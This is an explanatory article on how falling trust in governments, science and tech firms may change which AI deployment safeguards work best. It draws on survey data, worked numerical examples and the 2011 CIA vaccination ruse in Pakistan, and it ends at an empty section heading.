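# Does declining trust in institutions change which AI deployment strategies are safe?

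## Institutional trust and how it could affect AI safety

Institutional trust is a person's expectation that a body such as a government, a court, a health agency or science itself will act competently and fairly. It matters for AI safety because many safeguards work through institutions. Fact-checkers attach warnings to false images. A chatbot may answer a medical question by repeating a national health agency's advice, and a company may report a user's threats to the police. Regulators approve some uses and forbid others, and developers decide who gets access to their strongest models. These safeguards all need people to have some respect for the institution involved, or at least to tolerate it.

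A deployment strategy is the set of choices about who may use an AI system, through which channel, with which safeguards and under whose oversight. One company might put a model on the open web, with a filter for dangerous requests and with health answers drawn from an official agency, while another sells the same model only to hospitals and relies on doctors to catch its mistakes. If the public loses faith in health agencies, the open-web strategy may lose part of its protection, but the hospital strategy may hardly change. Few researchers have compared whole strategies at different levels of trust to test whether this effect is strong enough to change which one is safest. Most of the evidence comes by analogy from vaccination, public health and social media.

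Trustworthiness, meaning whether an institution deserves trust, is a separate matter. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) notes that low trust is sometimes warranted. Scientists have experimented on non-white people in violation of ethical rules, and this history has reduced participation in research among some populations. Trust can also be higher than an institution deserves. In 2025, median confidence in the national government was 62% in autocracies and 47% in liberal democracies (Gallup, *Global Confidence in Institutions*, 2026), although liberal democracies have fair elections and real limits on executive power. Some people in autocracies may be afraid to answer honestly, but fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since only 47% in the same countries expressed confidence in the honesty of their elections.

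### How surveys measure trust

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, regularly surveys people's trust in institutions. It defines trust as a person's belief that another person or institution "will act consistently ...". Participants rate how much they trust the national government from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Answers from 0 to 4 count as low or no trust, 5 as neutral, and 6 to 10 as "high or moderately high" trust. In the latest round, reported in *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), 40% of people across 33 member countries had high or moderately high trust, 43% had low or no trust and 15% were neutral.

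The upper band groups lukewarm answers of 6 with answers of 10. The average weights every country equally, so Iceland counts as much as Japan. Most national samples came from online quota sampling rather than random sampling.

Other pollsters word their questions differently and count different answers as trust. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, counts people who trust the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". Gallup reads out a list of institutions and offers four answers: a great deal of confidence, quite a lot, some, or very little. Its headline figures count only the first two. In Gallup's *June Wave 1 Final Topline* (2026), a poll of 1,001 American adults, 20% gave one of those two answers for large technology companies. Another 38% answered "some", so including them would have raised the figure to 58%.

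The choice of cut-off can create or erase a trend in trust. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80% in the General Social Survey from 1973 to 2024. But the share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022. Which measure matters for a safeguard depends on how much confidence people need for the safeguard to work. People need little confidence to read a health leaflet, but they probably need more to let a chatbot's official answer overrule a friend's advice.

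Cologna's team measured trust in scientists with twelve questions instead of one. They surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries between November 2022 and August 2023, and combined the answers into an index from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The mean was 3.62, and country scores ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt, all above the midpoint of 3. The index covers four qualities, and scientists scored highest on competence (4.02), followed by integrity (3.58), benevolence (3.55) and openness to other people's views (3.33). About 78% of respondents thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, while 42% thought scientists pay attention to what others think.

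Small differences between countries on this index mean little. The same fourfold structure appeared across the countries (configural invariance), but the index failed the stricter tests. A step from 3 to 4 may therefore be larger in one language than in another, and two equally trusting populations may have different averages.

### Is trust declining?

Trust is declining in some institutions, in some places. The data covering the longest period come from 3,377 surveys by 50 research projects in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. Political scientists who work with such data separate representative institutions (parliaments, governments and political parties) from implementing institutions, which carry out policy (the civil service, courts and police). In democracies, trust in parliament fell by about 8 percentage points between 1990 and 2019 and trust in government by about 7, according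 to a regression on individual answers. Over the same period, trust in the police rose by about 12 points and trust in the civil service by about 5, while trust in legal systems showed no clear trend. The size of the fall depends on the method, and another standard technique gives 18 points for parliament.

Even for parliaments, the decline in trust was far from universal. Trust fell in about 36 democracies, including Brazil, France, South Korea and the United States, and rose in six (Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland). In most individual countries, it rose and fell without a trend. Trust in the police was only weakly correlated with trust in elected bodies over time within countries (0.11 to 0.17), so a safeguard that relies on the police does not automatically weaken when people lose trust in parliament.

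More recent surveys show a pause in the decline. Among the 18 countries with OECD data for every round, the share of people with high or moderately high trust in national government fell from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023, then partly recovered to 42.7% in 2025. It barely changed across the 29 countries surveyed in both 2023 and 2025. Trust rose 22 points in Japan between 2021 and 2025, but fell in France and Chile after 2023. Institutions rank in the familiar order, with 63% of people trusting the police, 54% the courts, 45% the civil service and 40% the national government. The OECD reads these differences as a possible sign of "skeptical trust", in which citizens judge each body by what it does.

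Gallup goes further and rejects the idea of a general decline. In its surveys of more than 140 countries, median confidence in courts, elections, banks and the military is higher than it was 20 years ago, and confidence in national governments is about the same. These results differ from the longer series partly because they cover different dates and countries. Gallup's polls began in 2006 and include autocracies, where confidence in government has risen sharply since the COVID-19 pandemic. In liberal democracies, confidence in government was lowest in 2012, at 35%, in the years after the financial crisis, and its recovery to 47% came partly after the longer series had ended. The United States, Britain and France are exceptions in Gallup's data too, with falling confidence in many institutions.

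The evidence on trust in science is less settled. The mean of 3.62 comes from a survey taken once, so it cannot show a trend. *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* (Salisbury, October 2026) reports on a newer survey of more than 140,000 people in which trust in science fell worldwide, with the United States as a surprising exception. Both results can be true, since trust can be moderately high and falling. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* is consistent with the American exception. In its latest reading, 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, down from 87% in April 2020 but hardly changed since the end of 2021.

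The OECD's 33-country average does not include the United States. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that 17% of Americans trusted the federal government at least most of the time in September 2025, compared with 73% in 1958 and 77% in 1964. Most of the decline happened by 1980, when Vietnam, Watergate and a poor economy had brought the figure down to about a quarter, and later recoveries did not last. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported record lows in October 2026 for trust in the government to handle domestic and international problems, and for trust in each of its three branches.

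Confidence in private institutions is also low. Average confidence across 14 American institutions was 27% in June 2026, one point above the record low, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. Confidence in large technology companies, which run many AI safeguards themselves, fell from 32% in 2020 to 20% in 2026. The share of Americans with very little or no confidence in them rose from 32% to 41% in one year.

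US averages conceal opposite shifts in trust among Democrats and Republicans. Since the 1970s, people have trusted the federal government more when their own party holds the presidency. Between May 2024 and September 2025, Democrats' trust fell from 35% to 9% in Bell's figures while Republicans' rose from 11% to 26%, so the national figure fell by only five points. Trust in official information, which is closer to what AI safeguards use, shifted in the same way. AP-NORC (2026), a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. A chatbot that quoted federal agencies throughout those two years would have lost credibility with many Democrats and gained it with many Republicans.

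People also distinguish between an institution and those who work in it. SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) reports a February survey of 1,650 adults, who had significantly more confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. Rozansky's *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (2026) found that people stayed confident in their own doctors and clinics while confidence in American health institutions declined. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) summarises a YouGov survey of 4,262 adults in Britain, in which 63% gave scientists at least seven out of ten for trust. That share fell to 42% for scientists in government and 34% for those in private companies. Trust depended heavily on whether people felt that scientists were on their side.

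To judge whether trust threatens a particular safeguard, a designer needs to know baseline trust. This is how much the people the safeguard has to reach trust the relevant institution before the safeguard is introduced. A national average is of little use for this. Attitudes to AI also vary by country.

### Four ways trust could matter

People may ignore the safeguard, because a warning works only if the reader gives weight to whoever issued it. In a hypothetical example, a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then sees a fact-checker's warning on it. If the reader believes the checker flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones, the probability that the claim is true should drop from 50% to 11%. If the reader believes the checker flags true and false claims equally often, the warning carries no information and the probability stays at 50%. A reader who believes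 the checker mostly suppresses the truth, flagging 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones, should raise the probability to 67%.

Someone who thinks a fact-checker is useless and someone who thinks it is dishonest would both land in the bottom band of a trust survey. A warning would have no effect on the first but would push the second towards believing the falsehood. Experiments on fact-checkers' labels can test how often real readers respond this way. Evidence for the milder effect, in which people ignore the warning, comes from the pandemic. Cologna and colleagues cite research in which people in societies with high trust in science complied more with public health measures and had more confidence in vaccines. This evidence applies to AI only by analogy, and it is a correlation between societies that differ in many other ways.

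Distrust may also cause displacement, in which people avoid a safeguard by switching to a product or source that lacks it. For example, someone who suspects that a chatbot passes conversations to the police can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on a private computer. Displacement is easy to miss because the people who leave no longer appear in the company's statistics, so complaints fall and the remaining users look safer. It also requires an alternative, so the same level of distrust may do little harm in a market with one product and a great deal in a market with twenty.

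Institutions can be wrong. If a health agency's dosing table contains an error, a chatbot that repeats the table passes the error to everyone who asks, and the people who trust the agency act on it. Distrust protects people in this case. In an AP-NORC poll, 46% of American voters said they were extremely or very concerned about the federal government publicly discrediting election results. Their concern doesn't prove that this will happen, but a developer who told its chatbot to treat federal statements about elections as final would be assuming that it won't.

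Finally, high trust can lead officials and the public to over-rely on a system, accepting its output without the checking it needs. A caseworker who trusts the agency that bought a risk-scoring program may stop reading the files behind the scores, and an applicant who trusts the agency may never appeal. Errors then go uncorrected for longer than they would if people were more skeptical. Some distrust therefore contributes to safety, because appeals, audits and complaints all start with someone who has doubts.

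Falling trust makes people more likely to ignore safeguards or switch to systems without them, but rising trust makes an institution's mistakes more harmful and reduces the checking that would expose them. Which effect is larger depends on how trustworthy the institution is, which surveys of trust don't measure.

### When the better safeguard changes

Distrust could affect a safeguard in three ways that are easy to confuse. It could weaken the safeguard, which would still help people who distrust its source, but less than it helps others. It could make the safeguard backfire, leaving those people worse off than if nobody had used it. Or it could change which safeguard works best, so that the best one at high trust is no longer the best at low trust. Only this last effect is a reason to replace one working safeguard with another.

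An invented example makes the difference plain. Measure A, say a warning in the name of a national health agency, cuts some harm by 30% among people who trust the agency and by 10% among everyone else. Measure B, say a short delay before a risky message goes out, needs no trust in anybody and cuts the harm by 18% for all. If *t* is the share of people who trust the agency, and everyone faces the same risk to begin with, A's total effect is

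0.30*t* + 0.10(1 − *t*) = 0.10 + 0.20*t*.

This equals 0.18 when *t* is 0.40, so A is the better measure when trust is above 40% and B is better when it is below. More generally, the two measures are equally effective when trust is (*b* − *l*) / (*h* − *l*), where *h* is A's effect among people who trust its source, *l* is its effect among the rest and *b* is the effect of B. If B cut harm by only 8%, A would be better at every level of trust, and its weaker effect among the distrustful would be a drawback but not a reason to drop it.

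In a second version of the example, A backfires and raises harm by 10% among people who distrust the agency, instead of cutting it by 10%. The table shows both versions of A beside B.

| Share who trust the agency | A with a weakened effect | A with backfire | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14% less harm | 2% more harm | 18% less harm |
| 40% | 18% less harm | 6% less harm | 18% less harm |
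| 60% | 22% less harm | 14% less harm | 18% less harm |
| 80% | 26% less harm | 22% less harm | 18% less harm |

With backfire, A needs 25% trust to reduce harm at all and 70% to beat B. Displacement can have a similar effect. If one in five distrustful users leaves for a product where the harm is twice as common, and the other four stay and get a 10% reduction, harm among distrustful users rises by 12% overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.12). An evaluator who measured only the users who stayed would report a 10% reduction in harm.

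The AP-NORC figures show how quickly real trust can cross such a threshold. If *t* is the share of people with at least moderate trust in federal information, and the invented effects stay the same, measure A would have cut harm in 2024 by about 24% among Democrats and 15% among Republicans, making it the right choice only for Democrats. In 2026 the figures would be about 18% and 20%, slightly better than B in both groups. But B is better under a stricter definition of trust. Only 16% of Americans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care in 2026, and at that level A would cut harm by 13%, clearly less than B. In a real trial the effects would also change with the definition, so evaluators have to settle what counts as trust before they compare the measures.

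In practice, the harm may also fall unevenly. If half the population trusts the agency but the other half starts out facing twice the risk, only a third of the harm falls on people who trust it. A's total effect then drops to just under 17%, and B is the better measure even though trust stands at 50%. People who trust a health agency also differ from people who do not in party, education and much else, so a gap of 30% against 10% between the groups does not prove that winning back trust would raise the 10% to 30%, or that a fall in trust would lower the 30%.

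Instead of choosing one measure for everyone, a company could show the agency's warning to people who trust the agency and impose the delay on the rest. At 40% trust, this would cut harm by about 23%, more than either measure alone. But the company would have to know or guess which users distrust the government and keep a record of this, and users who learned of the record might well trust the company less.

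## Trust in governments and trust in AI across countries

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people who distrust their government usually expect less from its use of AI, but that countries with high trust in government are not reliably more hopeful about government AI than countries with low trust. Both findings come from the 2025 round of the OECD's trust survey, the first to include questions about attitudes to government AI, so they cannot show whether these attitudes have worsened as trust has fallen. They concern AI directly, unlike the evidence from vaccination and public health, but they measure opinions and are only indirect evidence of whether a safeguard works.

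### Six expectations of government AI

The OECD asked people how confident they were, from 0 to 10, that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve six outcomes. Two were about performance, which meant tailoring services better to individual needs and lowering costs. The other four were about conduct, which meant protecting personal information, keeping humans in charge of final decisions in critical areas, being open about where AI is used, and treating people fairly. An answer of 6 or more counted as confidence, and each person's score was the number of outcomes they were confident about, from 0 to 6.

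On average across member countries, 35% of people were confident about none of the six outcomes, which made 0 the most common score. Another 25% were confident about one or two, 19% about three or four, and 22% about five or six. Confidence was highest for tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%), and lowest for protecting personal information (32%). The percentages for all six outcomes add up to an average score of about 2.2.

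The OECD labels the 35% "very skeptical", which is too strong for some of them. Someone who answered 5 or "don't know" to all six questions also scored 0, and up to a quarter of people gave one of those answers to any given question. The group therefore includes both people who expect government AI to go badly and people who have no view of it. Half of all respondents had only a general idea of what AI is, and 8% were not familiar with the term.

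Some groups that trust the government less are also warier of its AI. A score of 0 was more common among people who felt they might face discrimination (40%) and among the least educated (42%, compared with 28% of the highly educated). Older people trust the national government slightly more than younger people do, but they were more likely to give a score of 0 (41% of those aged 50 and over, compared with 24% of those under 30). A government that older citizens trust can therefore still struggle to persuade them to accept an AI service.

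### Why individuals and countries give different answers

More than 40% of people in Norway, Iceland, Ireland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Latvia and the Slovak Republic scored 0 on hopefulness, while people in South Korea and Switzerland were notably more hopeful. Koreans were more hopeful than Norwegians even though trust in parliament had risen over the long run in Norway and fallen in South Korea.

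This can happen even though people who trust their government are more hopeful about its AI in every country. In a hypothetical example, 70% of people in country A trust the government, compared with 30% in country B. In both countries, people who trust the government are 20 percentage points more likely to be hopeful about its AI.

| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who trust the government | 70% | 30% |
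| Hopeful, among people who trust it | 40% | 50% |
| Hopeful, among people who do not | 20% | 30% |
| Hopeful, whole country | 34% | 36% |

Country A's higher trust gives it an 8-point lead in hopefulness (a 20-point gap times a 40-point difference in trust). But people in B are 10 points more hopeful than people in A with the same level of trust, perhaps because their government's online services work well. Overall, B is 2 points more hopeful than A.

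Trust in government is related to hopes for AI within both countries, though the first and last rows alone might suggest otherwise. Inferring a relationship between individuals from group averages is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. The reverse mistake is to predict from the 20-point gap that B, as the low-trust country, will be more hostile to government AI. A company choosing where to launch a government-backed chatbot would learn little from a ranking of countries by trust.

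Neither pattern shows what would happen if trust fell. If distrust itself makes people sceptical, a fall in A's trust from 70% to 50% would cut the hopeful share from 34% to 30%. But the share might not change at all if something else, such as money worries, causes both the distrust and the scepticism.

Pooling people from both countries would also be misleading. If A and B were the same size, 43% of all trusting people and 27% of all distrustful people would be hopeful, a gap of 16 points, even though the gap within each country is 20 points. The OECD's regression avoids this problem by using country fixed effects, which compare each person only with others in the same country.

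### Confidence in regulation as a predictor

The regression estimates how many more of the six outcomes a person is confident about if they hold a certain view of government, controlling for age, sex, education, familiarity with AI, country and their other views of government. Among these views, confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately was the strongest predictor. People who had it were confident about 0.75 more outcomes than otherwise similar people, a third of the average score. Trust in the national government, trust in the civil service and the belief that agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes (0.25 more outcomes) were weaker predictors. Familiarity with AI, one of the OECD's controls, was about as strong a predictor as confidence in regulation. People who felt able to explain AI to others were confident about 0.74 more outcomes than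 people who did not know what it was.

The 0.75 for regulation may partly measure one opinion twice, because the survey question on regulating new technologies gives artificial intelligence as its example. A person who thinks the government will handle AI well is likely to say so in answer to that question and again when asked about government AI.

The belief that the country will cut greenhouse gas emissions also predicted 0.39 more outcomes, although emissions have little to do with chatbots or benefit claims. The OECD suggests that people judge whether their government can deal with difficult, long-term problems in general. Alternatively, some respondents may give higher numbers to everything. If the OECD is right, a regulator with a good record on AI might keep people's confidence while trust in politicians falls. This is untested, because nobody has followed the same people while their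 view of the regulator changed.

Across member countries, 42% of people thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately, about the same as in 2023. The share was 60% in Switzerland and 26% in Latvia, and in South Korea it rose by 12 percentage points in two years.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Confidence in AI regulation also depends on who regulates. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* is based on a spring 2025 survey of adults in 25 countries. Across those countries, the median share who trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

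People's trust in each power to regulate AI mostly matched their general opinion of that power. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of people with an unfavourable view. In Poland, the figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. Trust was also higher among people excited about AI. In Greece, 62% of people mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those mainly concerned.

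People who distrust one regulator may still trust another. Only 43% of supporters of Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party, trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. But supporters of such parties in Europe were generally more likely than other people to trust the United States. So a label saying that a product meets EU rules might do little to reassure an Alternative for Germany voter, who might still accept an American label.

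People's trust in their own governments to regulate AI varies just as widely. In March and April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, gives the results by country. The average was 54%. Trust was highest in Southeast Asia, with 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia, 73% in Malaysia and 70% in Thailand. It was lowest in the United States (31%), Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%).

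Ipsos's ranking differs from a ranking of general trust. Japan, where trust in the national government has risen sharply, is second from the bottom. In Chile, 67% trusted the government to regulate AI, but in the OECD survey 37% of Chileans thought that agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes. Different wording and samples probably explain some of that gap.

The American figures show how much wording can matter. In the same spring, 44% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, 13 points more than when Ipsos asked about the government and responsible regulation. Pew's figure included people who had only "some" trust. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country on AI.

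Low trust in the regulator did not lead most Americans to want less regulation. Stanford HAI reports that a 2025 poll of all 50 states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project found that 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and the rest were unsure. People can therefore expect a government to regulate AI badly and still want it to try, so a drop in trust in government does not necessarily mean that the public would accept removing safeguards.

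Rivalry between countries adds to these differences. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least, with the EU, technology companies and research institutes in between. People who saw AI as beneficial to society and who supported international cooperation trusted more of these bodies, including the rival government. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits might narrow the gap, but the correlation does not show that they would, since people who are already cooperative may trust more.

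Trust in a country also differs from respect for its technology. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, and in 11 of those countries a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. But The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that this did not make China the more trusted of the two.

### Lower acceptance in democracies

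People in autocracies have more confidence in their governments than people in liberal democracies do, so they might also accept AI more readily. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, found that people in less democratic countries do accept it more. Their data came from an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries by Gillespie and colleagues. They compared each country's average answers with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. A country one point higher on the index scored 0.13 points lower on acceptance of AI, 0.17 lower on how trustworthy people thought AI was, and 0.18 lower on willingness to rely on it.

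Most of this difference disappeared when the comparison allowed for age, education, national income and knowledge of AI. The three figures fell to 0.05, 0.07 and 0.04, and the last was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Even a five-point rise on the democracy index, such as from a hybrid regime to a full democracy, went with a drop of only 0.2 to 0.3 points on scales from 1 to 7. The full model also has eleven predictors for 47 countries, which leaves little data to separate their influences. However, the negative link remained when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the boom in generative AI.

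Kiss and Rosa-García offer two untested explanations for why people in democracies are warier of AI. People who are used to unexplained official decisions may ask for fewer explanations from a computer, or people may defend whatever system they live under and extend that loyalty to AI. Sampling may also contribute to the difference. Stanford HAI notes about the same survey that online panels in emerging economies can contain too many young, urban and educated people. The Nigerian panel clearly did, but the gaps between countries remained after adjusting for age and education.

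The finding is compatible with the weak link between countries in the OECD data, because OECD members are mostly democracies, so the data include little contrast with autocracies. It also comes entirely from national averages, so it can't show that committed supporters of democracy are warier of AI than people in the same country with authoritarian views. High acceptance of AI may lead to more over-reliance on it, especially where people have few ways to challenge the government.

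### Chinese users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, studied individuals instead of countries, asking whether trust in the Chinese government changes how users see DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and ChatGPT, its American competitor. China restricts access to ChatGPT, so users there reach it through virtual private networks or copies of the service.

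The survey ran online from February to April 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. Of 476 people who answered, 405 passed the attention checks. All were adults living in mainland China who had used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product in the previous three months, and many were students. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One set measured cognitive trust, a judgement that the chatbot is competent and reliable. Another measured affective trust, an emotional attachment to the chatbot, and included a statement about being willing to share one's emotional state with it. A third measured institutional trust, with statements about the Communist Party, the government and officials who deal with AI.

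Users trusted DeepSeek slightly more than ChatGPT on competence (3.58 against 3.50) and clearly more on attachment (3.44 against 3.18). DeepSeek's lead grew with trust in the government. In the table, low and high institutional trust mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Type of trust | Institutional trust | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
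| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

Users with little trust in the government rated the two chatbots almost equally, and they rated both lower than high-trust users did. This does not support Huang and colleagues' argument that low-trust users would lean towards the foreign model because it seems more independent. Even for ChatGPT, which the Chinese government neither controls nor endorses, cognitive trust was 0.24 points higher in the high-trust group than in the low-trust group. Distrust of the government went with weaker trust in AI generally, and especially in the domestic product. Again, some of this pattern may come from people who choose high numbers on every scale.

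"Low" trust is also relative here. Institutional trust averaged 3.67 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so the low-trust point is about 2.9, just under the middle of the scale. The study provides little evidence about people who deeply distrust the government. People who had stopped using Chinese chatbots altogether, who might be cases of displacement, could not take part.

The questionnaire may have enlarged the effect. Participants answered questions about the Party and the government before rating either chatbot, which could have brought national loyalty to mind. Several of the government questions were about AI policy, the same overlap as in the OECD regression. Huang and colleagues also suggest that trusting users see a Chinese chatbot's content filters as protection, but their trust scales contain no question about filters.

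The higher attachment scores may be the most useful result for deployment. People who trust the government said they were more willing to confide in the domestic chatbot. This may bring them help they would not otherwise seek if the company protects what they tell it, but the most trusting users face the greatest risk if it hands conversations to the authorities.

### Attitudes and harm

The same level of trust in a survey can accompany more harm or less. Distrust protects people only when the institution is wrong, so its effect depends on how often the system makes mistakes, which most poll respondents have no way of knowing. The OECD survey asked how agencies could use AI in the future, so many respondents were judging systems they had never encountered and that might not exist yet. The OECD presents such surveys as a complement to measures of what systems do in practice.

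Attitudes toward AI also don't reliably predict whether people use it. Stanford HAI reports that in the 47-country survey behind the democracy study, 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly, but only 53% trusted it for work. At least one employee in twenty was therefore using AI without trusting it. These employees may check its answers carefully, or they may not have time to. Checking is much safer, but trust scores don't measure it.

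To find out whether trust changes which safeguard works best, researchers need to measure people's trust and then randomly assign them to different safeguards. For instance, half might get a chatbot's medical advice with the health ministry's name on it, and half the same advice with a link to the underlying studies. They would then count how many people in each group took the wrong dose, separately for those who trust the ministry and those who don't.

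## Polio vaccination in Pakistan after the CIA's fake vaccination campaign

In 2011 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover for spying. After the press exposed it, vaccination fell in the districts most sympathetic to the Taliban, relative to the rest of the country. This evidence comes from children's vaccination records, so it measures behavior rather than the stated attitudes that polls measure. The evidence applies to AI safeguards by analogy.

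### The campaign in Abbottabad

By early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. It wanted DNA from the children in the compound to compare with a sample from his dead sister. A Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, ran a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the area, and the CIA planned to test the used needles for DNA. Afridi's wife and lawyer say he did not know he was working for the CIA.

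Health workers in the campaign went from door to door giving real doses of vaccine, according to *He Led the CIA to bin Laden—and Unwittingly Fueled a Vaccine Backlash* (Mullaney and Hassan, 2015). At the compound, a woman told Afridi that nobody was home. He apparently got no DNA, but he obtained a phone number for bin Laden's courier, which helped make the case for the raid that killed bin Laden on 2 May 2011. Pakistani agents arrested Afridi three weeks later, and the *Guardian* revealed the ruse on 11 July.

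Early coverage, such as NPR's *CIA Schemed To Get DNA Of Osama Bin Laden's Kids* (2011), called the programme "fake". A senior American official later objected to the word because many children had received vaccine. The official had a point. The deception was about the programme's purpose, but a parent who hears of a "fake vaccination" may well doubt what is in the syringe.

Pakistan expelled six foreign employees of the charity Save the Children, which said its only contact with Afridi was one brief meeting at a conference. The deans of 12 American public health schools protested in January 2013, and that August the CIA's director banned the agency from using vaccination programmes in its operations.

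### How the Taliban used the disclosure

The Pakistani Taliban opposed polio vaccination before the CIA's fake campaign. Animesh Roul, in a 2014 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, traces their propaganda to 2006, when the cleric Maulana Fazlullah used illegal radio sermons to call polio vaccination a plot to make Muslims impotent. His faction was also the first to describe the campaigns as Western espionage. In July 2011, the public learned that the CIA had used one vaccination campaign for spying.

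In June 2012 Hafiz Gul Bahadur, a commander in the tribal area of North Waziristan, banned polio vaccination there until American drone strikes ended. *N Waziristan warlord bans polio vaccination* (Nasruminallah, 2012) quotes his pamphlet: "Polio campaigns are also used to spy for America against the Mujahideen". The pamphlet named Afridi as an example. In the same week, tribal elders announced their own boycott until the government supplied electricity, a demand unrelated to trust in vaccines.

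Violence followed the fake campaign. Roul reports almost no attacks in 2010 and 2011, but counts at least 56 people killed between June 2012 and August 2014, mostly female health workers and their guards.

### Comparing districts and birth cohorts

A fall in vaccination after 2011 could have many causes, including floods, poverty and war. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) isolated the effect of the disclosure by comparing children born at different times in different districts. The main data came from a government household survey of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. The study counted a dose only if the interviewer saw it on the child's vaccination card, because parents' memories are unreliable.

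Most Pakistani children who get the polio vaccine get their first dose within three months of birth. Children born from July 2011 on were therefore fully exposed to the news, while most parents of children born before March 2011 had already decided whether to give the first dose when it broke. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann left out the children born in between.

To measure sympathy for the Taliban, they used each district's vote in 2008 for the MMA, a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the movement. It won 3% of the national vote but more than 20% in some districts. They then estimated, in simplified form,

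*Y* = *β*(*P* × *S*) + district effect + birth-month effect + age effect + controls + error.

*Y* is 1 if the card shows the dose and 0 if it does not, *P* is 1 for children born after the disclosure, and *S* is Islamist support in standard deviations. The district effect removes permanent differences between districts, such as remoteness. The birth-month effect removes anything that affected all Pakistani children born in a given month. *β* is the extra change in vaccination associated with each additional standard deviation of Islamist support. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

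The comparison between districts gives a causal answer only if vaccination rates would otherwise have followed parallel trends in all of them. Nobody can observe that, but the gap between more and less Islamist districts showed no trend among children born too early to be affected, which supports the assumption.

### How far vaccination fell

| First dose | Children with a recorded dose | Fall per standard deviation of Islamist support | Fall as a share of the average |
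| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | 5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points | 19% |
| All three | 24.9% | 5.7 points | 23% |

The polio estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In the published version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022) report that vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to those at the 10th.

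These figures do not mean that vaccination fell by a quarter across Pakistan. The method cannot detect a national fall, because the birth-month effect absorbs any change shared by every district. In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, children were about as likely to be vaccinated at each age after the disclosure as before it.

The 42% figure counts only vaccinations recorded on a card. It leaves out children whose parents reported polio drops given on the doorstep but had no record of them, so true coverage was higher. Only 3.6% of parents said their child had received no polio vaccine, and that share was lower in the later survey. Parents may have become more reluctant without admitting it to an interviewer. The share who could produce a card did not fall, which makes it less likely that families had stopped keeping records.

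The gap narrowed within about a year, with a smaller effect among children born after mid-2012. By then, vaccinators had started involving local clerics and carrying religious rulings in favour of vaccines on their phones. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest that this contributed to the recovery but do not test it. They contrast the recovery with cases of medical abuse whose effects lasted for generations, such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The Abbottabad children received a sound vaccine, which may be why trust returned faster.

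### Other explanations

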